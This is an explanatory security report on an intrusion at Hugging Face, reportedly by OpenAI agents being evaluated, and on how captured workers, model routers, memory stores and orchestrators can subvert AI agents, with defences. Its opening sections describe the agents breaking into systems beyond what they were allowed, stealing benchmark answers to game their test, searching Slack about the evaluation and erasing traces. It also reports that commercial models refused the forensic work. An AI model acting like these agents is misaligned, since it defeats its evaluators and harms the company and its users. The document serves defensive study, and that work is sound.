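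Another credential gave the intruder access to Hugging Face's source code on GitHub, a service where developers store and review code. The intruder could use this credential to change code, propose changes for review and write to the lists of open issues. The intruder proposed a change containing a malicious build script, which would have searched the build system for more credentials if it had run.

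### Two slow days and a fast one

The earliest recovered action took place on a Thursday, and the intruder became an administrator of several clusters about 68 hours later, late on Saturday. The intruder spent most of that time on preparation and entry. Hatagale puts the move from a foothold to cluster administration at about thirteen hours, so it began on Saturday morning. Hugging Face's animated replay dates initial access and a first foothold to Thursday, so Hatagale seems to be counting from a later foothold. The replay also shows a spike in activity on Saturday.

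Defenders therefore had perhaps half a day before the intrusion spread from one worker to several clusters. That is much longer than the 86 seconds in Sharma and Sedai's reconstruction, and long enough for an engineer to act. But it was a weekend, and no alert reached the engineer on call.

Hugging Face used a language model to sort security alerts and connect related ones. In its disclosure of 16 July, the company credited this system with flagging the compromise. The system had correctly connected the first signals and recognised them as an attack, but according to the company's later timeline, quoted in *Deviant Machines*, it "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the oncall team".

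The last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access. By then the intruder had held administrator access to several clusters for more than 39 hours.

### Which barriers held

Several defences did stop the intruder. Intelliway lists most of them, and Delinea adds a second database that the intruder managed to read.

| Barrier | Outcome | Reason |
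|---|---|---|
| Handling of uploaded datasets | Failed | The loading program returned local files and ran code from a dataset's settings |
| Separation of container and node | Failed | The container could collect the node's credentials, and no rule banned privileged containers |
| Storage of secrets | Failed | One object held 136 keys, some of them long-lived |
| Entry to the private network | Failed | A reusable key admitted machines from outside |
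| Separation of clusters | Failed | Several clusters accepted one credential with full rights |
| Password on an internal database | Failed | The password never changed, and the intruder had found it |
| Security alerts | Failed | The system recognised the attack but didn't call an engineer |
| Cloud permissions | Held | The cloud refused 84 operations on the credential store, and no attempt to change cloud resources succeeded |
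| Allow list on a managed database | Held | The database rejected connections from sources not on the list |
| Rules for automatic builds | Held | Execution policies blocked the malicious script |

According to Delinea, the intruder used a fixed password to read an internal database at 19:59 UTC on 11 July, though investigators found no sign that it had changed anything. A second, managed database also checked where a connection came from, and the intruder couldn't get past that check from the machines it tried.

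Similarly, the intruder used a valid token to propose a change on GitHub, but the execution policies limited what the build system would run, whoever proposed it. In each case where a barrier held, the system checked that the credential was genuine and also checked the origin of the connection, the rights of the account or the kind of action requested.

These barriers might eventually have failed. An allow list works only until the intruder controls a machine on the list, and this intruder was already an administrator of several clusters. The 84 refusals were also a missed opportunity to detect the intrusion. A worker that doesn't need the credential store should not send it requests, so a defender could treat even a few such refusals as evidence of a break-in.

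### What the intruder took and what it could have taken

The confirmed damage to customers was small. Hugging Face found that the intruder had read five customer datasets and some operational data about search queries. It found no changes to public models, datasets or Spaces, and it checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

From their names and contents, the five datasets appeared to hold challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of AI hacking ability. Hugging Face believes the intruder was being evaluated on ExploitGym and broke in to steal the answers. The damage was small partly because the intruder wanted so little. A thief looking for customer data or a saboteur might have done far more harm with the same access, so the limited damage is a poor guide to how well the barriers worked.

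Inside the company, the intruder ran code on dozens of servers, according to *Deviant Machines*, and gained root access on at least one. It also obtained the keys, the internal database and write access to source code described above. The Swarm traces investigators report that the agents searched the company's Slack messages for information about their evaluation, turned Hugging Face's workers into reusable infrastructure for their own work, and tried to remove traces of it.

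Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions against reading too much into the reassuring findings. The intruder may have had the access to change the code even if no unauthorised package was released, and some data could have left by another route even if the logs that investigators reviewed showed no sign of bulk copying. The finding about packages is stronger because Hugging Face could inspect its published files directly. Ruling out copying depended on the logs being complete, and the intruder had used several unusual channels.

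### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face closed both flaws in the loading program, removed the intruder from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had accessed, then began replacing others as a precaution. It introduced stricter admission rules and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach an engineer within minutes on any day of the week. The company advised its users to replace their access tokens, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to the police.

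Rebuilding the nodes alone would not have been enough, because the network key and the signing key both worked from outside. The new admission rules address the attacker's move from container to node, and the new alerts address the delay. Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure whether its clusters would keep sharing a connector credential.

Hugging Face had to find out which credentials the intruder had touched so that it could replace them. It gave the intruder's log to its own AI agents, which reconstructed the sequence of events and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

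The commercial models Hugging Face tried first had refused the task. The investigators needed to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish the investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, so it also didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log to an outside provider. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

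Hugging Face concludes, in the passage of the timeline that Willison quotes, that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A reusable key or an account with too many rights might once have gone unexploited because a person takes a long time to find and combine such mistakes. Agents can test many more routes and almost immediately replace one that fails. Most of the weaknesses in this case were of this ordinary kind.

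### What the four answers might have changed

Nobody has repeated the attack against a differently designed system, so the following are inferences from the recorded steps.

Dividing the system and narrowing its credentials would probably have changed the outcome most. If each cluster had accepted only its own connector credential, with only the rights the connector needed, the intruder would have had to break into each cluster separately instead of taking two in one second.

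Releasing keys only to machines that prove what software they run would probably have kept the 181 outside sandboxes off the network, because they couldn't have passed as Hugging Face's CI machines. This rule might not have protected the first worker's secrets, since that worker was running Hugging Face's own approved software, which contained the flaws.

Splitting the signing key among several nodes would have prevented the intruder from finding the whole key in one cluster's secrets, although someone with administrator access to several clusters might still have collected enough of the pieces. Replicating decisions would not have stopped the intruder from reading the five datasets.

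An engineer alerted early enough could have ended the intrusion on Saturday by cutting off the worker and its node before the intruder reached the shared connector credential. After 22:43 that evening, the engineer would have had to shut the intruder out of several clusters and replace the signing key.

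## What a captured machine can do to its agents and to the others

The Hugging Face intruder mostly used its access to read and copy data. An intruder with similar access could also change what agents do by controlling the worker they run on, the gateway to their models, the server that stores their memories, or the orchestrator that assigns their tasks.

Encrypted connections do not remove any of these powers. *TLS*, the standard protocol for encrypting internet connections, protects data while it travels between two machines. Each machine has to decrypt a message before it can use it, so an intruder on either one can read and alter the plain text. The connection still looks normal from the other end. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for proving agents' identities, points out that TLS doesn't tell the recipient what code an agent runs or who authorised it. Certificates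 on both sides would confirm that a message came from the expected machine, which is true even when an attacker controls that machine.

### Workers

At each step, the harness sends the model a *context*, the text the model works from. According to *ContextLeak* (2026), the context may include the user's prompt, the conversation so far and the list of installed tools. *ContextLeak* studies attackers who publish a malicious tool to steal this text. They can't read it directly, so they have to get the agent to choose their tool and copy the context into the tool's input. An intruder on the worker can read the context directly, because the harness assembles it in the worker's memory.

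When the intruder acts in an agent's name, other agents receive correctly addressed messages from an agent they already work with. They might notice a strange request or a sudden rise in traffic, but the intruder has the whole conversation to imitate and can let the impersonated agent continue its normal work. That agent is unlikely to notice anything because it has only the information in its context, which the intruder can edit.

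### Gateways and model servers

Most of the evidence on captured gateways comes from research on *API routers*, gateways that pass agents' requests to several model providers, often on behalf of strangers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. The router can therefore read everything that passes through it, including any credentials. It can also rewrite a *tool call*, the part of the model's reply that tells the harness to run a command or edit a file. The altered call has the correct format, and the agent never sees the original. A company's own gateway usually sits between agent and provider in the same way, so an intruder who captures it can do the same things.

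Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a summary of the study, the researchers sent a coding agent's tasks through each router, ran every returned command in a sandbox and watched for suspicious network connections and file changes. They also sent credentials that they owned and monitored through the routers.

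One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the model's replies. Somebody else used the planted cloud credentials sent through 17 of the free routers, and one router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50. Two of the nine code-inserting routers were set up to avoid detection. One did nothing malicious for its first 50 requests. The other inserted code only when an agent was running commands without asking for permission, and only on projects in certain programming languages. A short test would have missed both, so the number of malicious routers may be higher than nine. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and its 2% rate doesn't show how often attackers capture companies' own gateways.

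Liu and colleagues also set up weakly protected routers as decoys. Other operators found them and built them into their own services, sending strangers' traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could run commands without approval. A user chooses only the first router in such a chain and cannot see the ones behind it.

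Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether agents act on altered replies. They recorded a model provider's replies during three real software-repair tasks and replayed them through a router they controlled, so that any change in an agent's actions came from the tampering. In each run, the router inserted one of 400 malicious actions into a single reply, at a randomly chosen turn. These actions included running hostile code, stealing private data, installing a poisoned package and introducing a bug. The subtlest of the four insertion methods blended the action into newly generated text, so that there was no visible break where it had been added.

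Fu and colleagues tested each combination of agent and method in 1,200 runs, using 400 actions on each of three tasks. None of the four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked any of the malicious actions. Stricter settings made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but it enforces this through an instruction to the model, and the router inserted its action after the model had replied. Other settings have a model review each action before it runs, but the review request went through the same router. The tests left out the mode in which Claude Code repeatedly asks a person for approval, so they don't show how many malicious actions an attentive user would block.

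Users had little reason to be suspicious of the finished work. In a separate test of Claude Code with four different models, the simplest form of tampering reduced the rate of successful repairs by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

Checks that did not depend on the router helped somewhat. An allow list of known websites and software packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious actions. A reviewing model that Claude Code reached directly blocked 39% to 64%, although about half of the actions one reviewer blocked were harmless. A similar allow list stopped every sample in Liu and colleagues' main test. Those samples all fetched software from unapproved places or installed unapproved packages, whereas a quarter of Fu and colleagues' samples added buggy code, which an allow list cannot recognise. When Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about the list, every sample got past it.

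Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign each tool call so that the agent's machine can check it before acting. At the time of the study, they knew of no major provider that did this. A signature would reveal changes to a tool call but would not stop a router from copying secrets from requests.

Signatures would also do little against an intruder on the model server, who could change an answer before the provider signs it or replace the model with a weaker or doctored one under the same name. Agents might notice a drop in quality, but a model's answers vary anyway, and a doctored model could behave normally except on chosen subjects. Xie et al. and Fu et al. both assume an honest provider, so their experiments don't measure this danger.

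### Shared memory and orchestrators

Many agents store information from earlier work and retrieve it when it seems relevant. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how an attacker can send an agent misleading content that it stores. When an ordinary user later asks a harmless question, the agent retrieves this content, which changes its behaviour. Agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, which makes the attack easier.

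*MemMorph* (2026), which studies how false memories can steer an agent towards risky tools, considers two ways of planting them. An attacker can talk to the agent as an ordinary user and hope that it stores the intended memories, or write directly to the memory store, as an intruder on the memory server could. Writing directly gives the intruder more control, because a program may summarise or rewrite a user's words before storing them. When several agents share the store, a false entry can also reach agents that never had contact with the attacker, as Baek and colleagues note. The entry looks like any other memory to those agents, but they could become suspicious if it contradicted something they had learned elsewhere, or if the store kept a trustworthy record of who wrote each entry.

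An intruder who controls an orchestrator can immediately start giving instructions to agents, which expect to follow them because the orchestrator's job is to divide and assign work. The intruder could tell one agent to collect customer records "for a migration" and another to upload the resulting file, and neither would see anything unusual in its own part. An agent could refuse an obviously harmful task, and a user's signature on the original request could reveal changes to it. But the signature wouldn't show whether a subtask was a fair part of the request, because subtasks always differ from the whole.

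### How honest agents carry out an attacker's aim

Some systems have no orchestrator. Each agent does the part of a task it can handle and passes the rest to another agent of its choice. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm one malicious agent can do in such a chain in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. They used AgentNet, an existing system of this kind, with teams of four agents. Each agent held different pieces of information, and no agent could solve a task alone. The agents first practised on 20 tasks, then attempted 20 new ones five times each, with a randomly chosen agent acting maliciously.

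Without an attacker, teams running OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol solved 91% of the tasks, and teams running the smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 38%. The table shows the share of tasks that failed, counting only those that the team had solved without an attacker and in which the malicious agent then took part.

| What the malicious agent did | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a wrong answer | 100% | 100% |
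| Rewrote the user's task | 100% | 100% |
| Told an honest agent to give a wrong answer | 86% | 91% |
| Passed on a false intermediate result | 46% | 86% |
| Altered the record of completed work | 43% | 56% |

The Qwen figures are less certain because each comes from only about 19 to 25 runs. With gpt-6.1-sol, a typical task passed through about three steps, so the malicious agent took part in about 70% of the tasks although it was one of four team members.

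The malicious agent gave the user the wrong answer directly only in the first attack. In the third, it asked another agent to give the wrong answer. That agent usually complied, but sometimes recognised that the answer was false and gave the correct one. A user who traced the wrong answer to its source would find an honest agent on an uncompromised machine, and any signature on the answer would be genuine.

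The malicious agent also extracted secrets by asking other agents for their stored memories. The gpt-6.1-sol agents revealed 94% of the memories relevant to the task, measured by how closely the copied text matched the original. Qwen agents revealed 55%, mainly because they refused more often. The gpt-6.1-sol agents almost never revealed their system prompts, the standing instructions from their operators. Laws and colleagues think this is probably a result of training. Both teams solved about as many tasks as usual during these attacks, so the user would have little reason to investigate.

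The malicious agent could also waste resources by getting the other agents to do unnecessary work. In one attack, it padded the task by repeating the task's text, so gpt-6.1-sol agents had to read 7.7 times as much. In another, it appointed itself coordinator and required every agent to report back to it, which made the Qwen team take 3.2 times as long.

Laws and colleagues then tried a defence. Each agent signs its message and includes a digest of the previous one, forming a chain that nobody can edit undetected. Agents that check the whole chain can immediately detect a rewritten task, because it no longer matches the version the user signed. For attacks that leave the chain intact, such as a false result, a language model reviews the record afterwards and identifies a culprit. The defence included the malicious agent among those it blamed 98% of the time across all the attacks, and 83%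 of the time for false intermediate results. Where the fault lay in a message between two agents, the method blamed both, because it couldn't distinguish a cheating sender from a receiver making a false accusation.

These conditions favour the investigator. The language model was told that an attack had happened and that exactly one agent was responsible, so the 98% does not measure false alarms in normal use. Laws and colleagues also assumed that malicious agents do not cooperate, and excluded attacks on the physical infrastructure. An intruder on a worker with 50 agents would control all 50 and probably their signing keys. It could have one agent make a false statement and several others confirm it, each with a valid signature. The record would still help if investigators knew which machine each agent ran on, because they could see that the blamed agents shared a worker.

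### The shape of the network

How far such harm can spread depends partly on which agents are allowed to communicate, but a layout that limits one kind of attack may make another easier. Baek and colleagues compare two sets of experiments. In one, an attacker intercepted and changed messages between agents, and agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable. In the other, one agent tried to extract personal data from another, and chains and tree-shaped networks were generally among the layouts that leaked less.

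A likely explanation is that an agent in a chain receives messages from only one predecessor. It has no second source that might contradict a false message, but it also has few neighbours that could ask it for secrets. Baek and colleagues warn against ranking layouts from these results, because the attacker's powers and the harms measured differed between experiments.

Extra connections help only if agents use them to check one another. With the weaker Qwen model, some attacks that sent tasks on long detours left accuracy roughly unchanged or slightly higher, probably because the agents had more chances to share what they knew. The same detours reduced accuracy with gpt-6.1-sol.

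### One worker or the gateway

In the example of 600 agents, an intruder who captures one worker directly controls 50 agents, or 8% of the total. Suppose each task passes through three different agents picked at random from all 600. The chance that at least one of them runs on the captured worker is then 23%. If agents may pass tasks only within their own cluster of 200, the intruder can reach 58% of the tasks in that cluster and none in the other two, or 19% overall. The restriction lowers the total only slightly, but it prevents the intruder from reaching the 400 agents in the other clusters through passed tasks.

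An intruder who captures the gateway can read and alter the model's replies to all 600 agents, and so can interfere with every task even if the agents never talk to one another. The intruder can also get a worker to run a command, without breaking into that worker, by inserting a tool call into a reply. The command runs with the agent's permissions, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the agent's own safeguards may not stop it.

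An intruder on a worker reaches fewer agents than one on the gateway but has deeper access to them. It can read files that the agents never send to the model and use the agents' credentials for other services. An intruder on the gateway sees only the traffic that passes through it, but can insert a tool call that makes an agent read a file. The agent then usually sends the file's contents through the gateway in its next request to the model.

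An intruder who altered the replies to all 600 agents at once would probably attract attention. They would be much harder to notice if they changed one reply to one agent, or if they held off at first, like the router that waited for 50 requests.

Barriers beyond the gateway, such as a sandbox without tokens or the API server's own rules, still limit what a command inserted by an intruder can do. Human approval may not help if the gateway itself requests it, as in Podala Narasimha's design, because the intruder can skip the request.

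### What researchers have tested

Most experiments on agent security start with an attacker who can only send the agent text or offer it a tool. Of the 22 attack studies that Baek and colleagues examined closely, 16 tested a single agent, and so did ten of the 11 benchmarks. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) observes that agent safety researchers study an agent's inputs and outputs but assume that the code in between works correctly. *Agentao* (2026), a design for a harness that enforces security rules, states that it does not defend against a fully compromised host, kernel or operating-system account.

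The router studies are the main exception, since they measure what happens when a machine between the agent and the model is hostile. Even there, Fu and colleagues excluded attacks on the agent's own machine and on the provider's servers. *MemMorph* partly covers another case, since it lets an attacker write directly to the memory store.

Experiments with deceived agents provide some evidence about captured workers. An agent that receives a false message usually can't tell whether an attacker has deceived the sender or taken over the sender's machine, so honest agents should comply in both cases at roughly the rates found in Laws and colleagues' tests. The results probably understate the danger within the captured worker itself, because the intruder there doesn't need the agent's cooperation.

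## First answer: divide the system and narrow every credential

The damage an intruder can do from a captured worker depends on what that worker can reach, which the owner decides before the attack. Supporters of division therefore want no single machine to be able to reach much. Limits on access work even if nobody has noticed the intruder, which matters when an attacker can steal a container's credentials in 86 seconds, as in Sharma and Sedai's reconstruction. These limits also work against undiscovered flaws, because a request that exceeds the worker's rights fails however the intruder got in.

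The Hugging Face intrusion supports this view, since the limits on cloud permissions held while a shared connector credential opened several clusters.

### Zero trust

For years, most companies defended the edge of their network and trusted whatever was inside. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that once attackers are past the edge, nothing hinders their *lateral movement* from one compromised machine to others. Under *zero trust*, being inside the network gives no rights. Designers assume that an attacker is already there, and every request needs its own approval.

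Suppose an agent requests customer records. A *policy enforcement point*, such as a gateway in front of the database, holds the request while a *policy engine* decides whether to allow it. The engine checks who is asking, from which machine, whether that machine has its security updates, and whether the request fits earlier behaviour. If the engine approves the request, a *policy administrator* creates a credential for that session and has the enforcement point open the connection. The administrator can have the connection closed at any time. Approval for one resource doesn't carry over to another.

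NIST compares the area behind a checkpoint to an airport terminal, where staff trust everyone who has passed security. A checkpoint can't enforce rules on traffic that has already passed it, so the area behind it should be as small as possible. In the example of 600 agents, a checkpoint at the edge of each cluster would leave four workers trusting one another, while a checkpoint in front of every service would remove that trust.

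The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies apply the same ideas to AI agents. They recommend that each agent have its own keys, and that services refuse any agent or key missing from the registry. They also recommend that a central policy service decide on each request when it arrives. If a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an intruder can keep using an approval that is no longer justified.

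In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* ("super intelligence" is their term for advanced AI). They recommend limiting agents to the access their tasks require, using each machine once and then discarding it where possible, and sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. The document is about agents that exceed their instructions during training and testing, but the same barriers would also hinder outsiders who break in. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and it is sensible to expect the same of an attacker who uses agents.

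These practices are voluntary. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the US government's most detailed guidance so far on securing the sandboxes used in model tests. In early December, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, reported intrusions by AI agents across government and critical infrastructure and again urged tighter access controls (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

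### Four kinds of sandbox

A *container* is the weakest of the common sandboxes. It gives a program its own view of the machine's files, processes and network, but all containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use the kernel's services through *system calls*. Linux has several hundred of these, and a flaw in one of them may let a program escape its container. Containers are common because they start quickly and barely slow a program down.

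Sharma and Sedai found that nodes with GPUs, the processors that run AI models, often have to run containers in privileged mode for the hardware to work. An intruder in a privileged container often has access to the node without having to escape the container.

A *user-space kernel* is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the sandboxed code and the host. In gVisor, an open-source example from Google, this program handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker would typically have to break through both kernels. Young and colleagues found in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019) that system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and opening a file took up to 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since reworked how it handles both, so the delays are probably shorter now. Slower system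 calls would have little effect on an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model, but slower file opening could delay one that builds large software projects, because it opens thousands of files.

In a *microVM*, the processor's virtualisation features keep the sandbox's own kernel apart from the host. An attacker who defeats that kernel still has to break out through the small set of virtual devices that connect the microVM to the host. Amazon developed a widely used version called Firecracker. Agache, Brooker and colleagues reported in *Firecracker* (2020) that it could start running an application within 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 megabytes of memory per microVM. For the 50 agents on one worker, that would be under 250 megabytes, plus whatever each agent's own kernel and programs use. DeepSeek's node, which ran 524 microVMs in a day, shows that companies can use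 them in large numbers.

*Separate hardware* is the strongest of the four, because an intruder has to attack the next machine over the network. It is also the most expensive, because giving each agent its own machine would raise the number of workers in the example from 12 to 600, and most would be idle most of the time.

An owner can keep separate machines for the riskiest work, such as reading uploaded datasets. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, recommends the strongest practical isolation for any service that opens files from strangers, including services that only convert documents or resize images. A machine used only for this work needs few credentials, so an attacker who broke into it would gain little.

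### Network segments and outbound limits

Kubernetes lets every container in a cluster connect to every other unless the owner adds rules. NIST describes an alternative called *micro-segmentation*, which puts each resource or small group of resources on its own network segment behind a gateway that checks requests.

On an open network, the 12 workers in the example have 132 possible connections to one another, counting each direction separately. If workers can connect only within their own cluster, 36 remain. If agents send messages through a relay on another machine, the workers need no direct connections, and an intruder on one worker can't probe the others for flaws.

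These rules take work to maintain. NIST calls simple firewalls a very poor choice for micro-segmentation because they are costly to administer and hard to adapt quickly when the work changes. Where a rule runs also matters, because an intruder with root access to a captured worker can disable the firewall on that worker, but not one on a network switch or on the machine at the other end of the connection.

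Limiting outbound connections makes it harder for an intruder to receive commands and send out stolen data. Under a *default-deny* policy, a worker can contact only addresses on an approved list. For companies that find this hard, Kaspersky suggests starting by making all machines look up internet addresses through the company's own server, which blocks public file-sharing and text-sharing sites that attackers commonly misuse. Kaspersky also recommends blocking applications from the cloud's metadata service, where the Hugging Face intruder collected the node's credentials.

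An agent that maintains one payment service may need to reach only a few outside addresses, but a research agent that reads arbitrary web pages can't be limited to a short list. The owner can have a separate machine fetch the pages, so that the agent's own machine has no direct internet access. An intruder could still hide small amounts of data in the addresses requested, or send data out through a permitted site, as at Hugging Face.

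### From stored keys to brokers

Workload identities replace stored passwords, and SPIFFE is an open standard for them. In SPIRE, its best-known implementation, each node runs a small identity service. A newly started program requests an identity from this service without presenting a secret. The service identifies the requesting process through the kernel, compares details such as its user account and container image with a list of registered programs, and returns a short-lived certificate or token.

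SPIRE's central server gives each node only the identities registered for that node. An intruder who takes over a worker can obtain the identities of its 50 agents but not those of the other 550. This protection weakens if the owner registers every agent for all four workers in its cluster so that it can move freely between them. The intruder can then obtain 200 identities from one worker.

Zou and colleagues point out that a SPIFFE identity covers only the running program and, like a TLS certificate, doesn't establish who wrote the code, which package it came from or who operates it.

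By default, SPIRE's certificates last an hour and its tokens five minutes, so copies an intruder has taken stop working soon after the owner disconnects the machine. For privileged actions, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends issuing credentials only when they are needed.

When one agent passes work to another, it may also pass on some of its permissions. In InterSAGE, Zou and colleagues propose that each stage, from the developer through the operator to the running agent, can remove permissions but never add any. The limits are part of a signed credential, so a mistaken or malicious change to a later policy can't give an agent permissions that an earlier stage withheld. The proposal does not include performance measurements, so its overhead in practice is unknown.

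Two internet standards **bind a token to a private key**, so a stolen token is useless without that key. Under RFC 8705, published in 2020, the issuing service writes a fingerprint of the client's certificate into the token, and the receiving service checks that the client has connected with the same certificate. Under RFC 9449, published in 2023, the client instead signs a short statement for every request, giving the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving service checks the signature against the key named in the token. RFC 9449 also works when a gateway between the client and the service ends the encrypted connection.

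Both standards protect tokens that leak through a log or a database. They help less on a captured worker, where the intruder may find the private key in a file next to the token and copy both. If a security chip holds the key and never releases it, the intruder can use the key only from the captured machine, and loses access when the owner disconnects that machine. RFC 9449 also doesn't protect the contents of a request, so an intruder on a gateway could change what the agent asked for without invalidating the signature.

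Many outside services accept only ordinary API keys. A *credential broker* keeps such a key on a separate machine and calls the service for the agent, as Anthropic's proxy and the gateway in the example do.

An intruder on the worker can still ask the broker for anything the agents are allowed to do. Zero trust in general has this limit. In NIST's example, an attacker with the credentials and computer of someone in human resources may still be able to open the employee database. But a broker can restrict spending, the number of records returned or the kinds of action allowed, and it keeps the intruder from getting the key itself. Project Navi, a small company, has proposed to NIST that the broker should only grant permission, while a separate privileged program carries out the action.

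Few of these methods are new, but companies that build agents often leave them out. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that current practices in AI frequently violate basic security principles. Standards for agents are also unsettled. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's February 2026 paper on agent identity drew more than 600 formal responses. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) recounts that the subject came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the body that writes internet standards.

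### Calculating the blast radius

The *blast radius* of a machine is everything an attacker can reach from it with the credentials found there. An owner can work it out by drawing a graph with a point for every machine and every credential. Arrows run from each machine to the credentials an intruder on it could obtain, and from each credential to the machines it gives control of. The blast radius is every point reachable by following arrows from the captured machine.

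The table applies this to the 12 workers with 50 agents each. It assumes that every worker holds the shared credential, if there is one, and that the attacker captures workers at random. Averages are rounded.

| Credential giving control of other workers | Agents reached from 1 captured worker | From 2 | From 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| One shared within each cluster | 200 | 345 on average | 447 on average |
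| One shared by all clusters | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Removing the credential shared by all clusters helps most against an attacker who has captured only one worker. An attacker who has captured three will probably have workers in at least two clusters, and the credentials shared within each of those clusters then expose most of the system.

A single forgotten credential can undo much of this work. Suppose the owner removes the all-cluster credential from 11 workers but misses the twelfth. An attacker who captures a worker at random now reaches 96 agents on average, down from 600, but the worst case is still 600. An attacker might also choose a worker deliberately. NIST warns that network diagrams and the tools for managing access policies can show an intruder which accounts are most valuable, so these diagrams and tools need strong protection too.

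The graph is accurate only if the owner knows which services accept each credential. A graph based on what Railway intended its build credential to do would have missed the other services that accepted it. An owner can find such mistakes by trying every credential on a worker against every service, much as an attacker would. The simple graph can also exaggerate the danger, since some credentials work only from certain addresses, as did those for Hugging Face's managed database.

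Dividing a service reduces the number of agents a single break-in can affect, but it does not necessarily reduce the expected number affected overall. The company in the example could replace its one gateway with three, each with its own provider keys and serving one cluster. An intruder on one gateway would then reach the traffic of 200 agents instead of 600. But there would be three gateways to attack. If each were as likely to be compromised as the original, and independently of the others, the expected number of affected agents would be the same as before. The owner would still have a chance to protect the other two gateways after the first was compromised. If all three ran the same flawed software, though, an attacker might compromise them together.

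### Escapes from the sandbox

In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to NVIDIA's GPUs. While a container was starting, a helper program with full rights over the host accepted settings from the container's image. Someone who could run a malicious image could therefore take over the host, and the image needed only three lines of instructions. The danger was greatest at companies that rent out GPUs, where customers supply their own images and may share a machine. An attacker could have reached the data and models of every customer on that machine. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. NVIDIA released a fix.

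This flaw complicates the case for division because it was in software that sets up the container. Each component that builds or manages a sandbox adds code that may contain mistakes. Wiz concluded that owners should add a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, rather than rely on containers alone. But attackers can sometimes escape from virtual machines too. In March 2025 Broadcom fixed three flaws in its VMware products that attackers were already exploiting and that together let someone who controlled a virtual machine reach the host.

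The better reply is that limits on credentials can limit the damage from an escape. In the example, an attacker who gets from a sandbox to the host reaches 50 agents, and whether they get any further depends on those limits, which work independently of the sandbox. The company can also leave NVIDIA's toolkit off its workers, which don't need it or GPUs because the models run on the provider's machines. The provider can't avoid the toolkit's risk as easily, since it runs the models.

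### Processors shared between customers

An attacker may be able to read secrets from a neighbour on the same machine without escaping. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next, and the guesses leave traces that another program can measure. In *VMScape* (2025), Graf, Rüegge and colleagues used such traces from inside a virtual machine to read the memory of the host program that ran it, at 32 bytes per second on one generation of AMD processors. They took 772 seconds, about 13 minutes, to find and extract a disk-encryption key.

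Linux developers responded with a fix that reduces performance by about 1% in common workloads. An owner can also avoid the problem by keeping different customers, and tasks of very different sensitivity, on separate machines, though this leaves more capacity unused.

Short-lived credentials also help. At the speed of this attack, a five-minute token would have expired before the attacker could use it. A faster attacker might still use one in time. Expiry also doesn't protect long-lived secrets, so signing keys and provider keys shouldn't be on machines that run strangers' code.

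### Trust in the control plane

Critics also object that division only moves trust to the service that approves every connection, and that whoever controls that service controls everything. NIST concedes that a compromised policy administrator could open resources that would otherwise stay closed. In the example, an intruder who took over the token-signing service would have this kind of power, however carefully the company had separated its workers.

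The control plane is also a point of failure. If machines can't reach the policy service, they can't connect to one another, and NIST notes that an operational error could stop a whole organisation from functioning. One remedy it suggests is running the policy service in several locations. That helps against crashes and floods of traffic, but if each copy can approve requests alone, attackers have more targets.

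Supporters of division reply that every large system already has machines like this, and that division makes them easier to protect. A worker runs code written by models and reads text from strangers, while a token-signing service runs one small program that accepts a few kinds of request, so an attacker has far fewer ways into it. NIST adds that owners should log and audit every change to the policy service's settings. The logs need to be on machines that the policy service can't alter, or an intruder could erase the evidence.

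The company could also divide the control plane by giving each cluster its own token-signing service, with a key that only that cluster accepts. An intruder who captured one service could then act as 200 agents instead of 600. Dividing the machines without dividing the keys would achieve little, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. The drawback of separate services is that the company would have more of them to maintain and would need explicit rules for agents that work across clusters.

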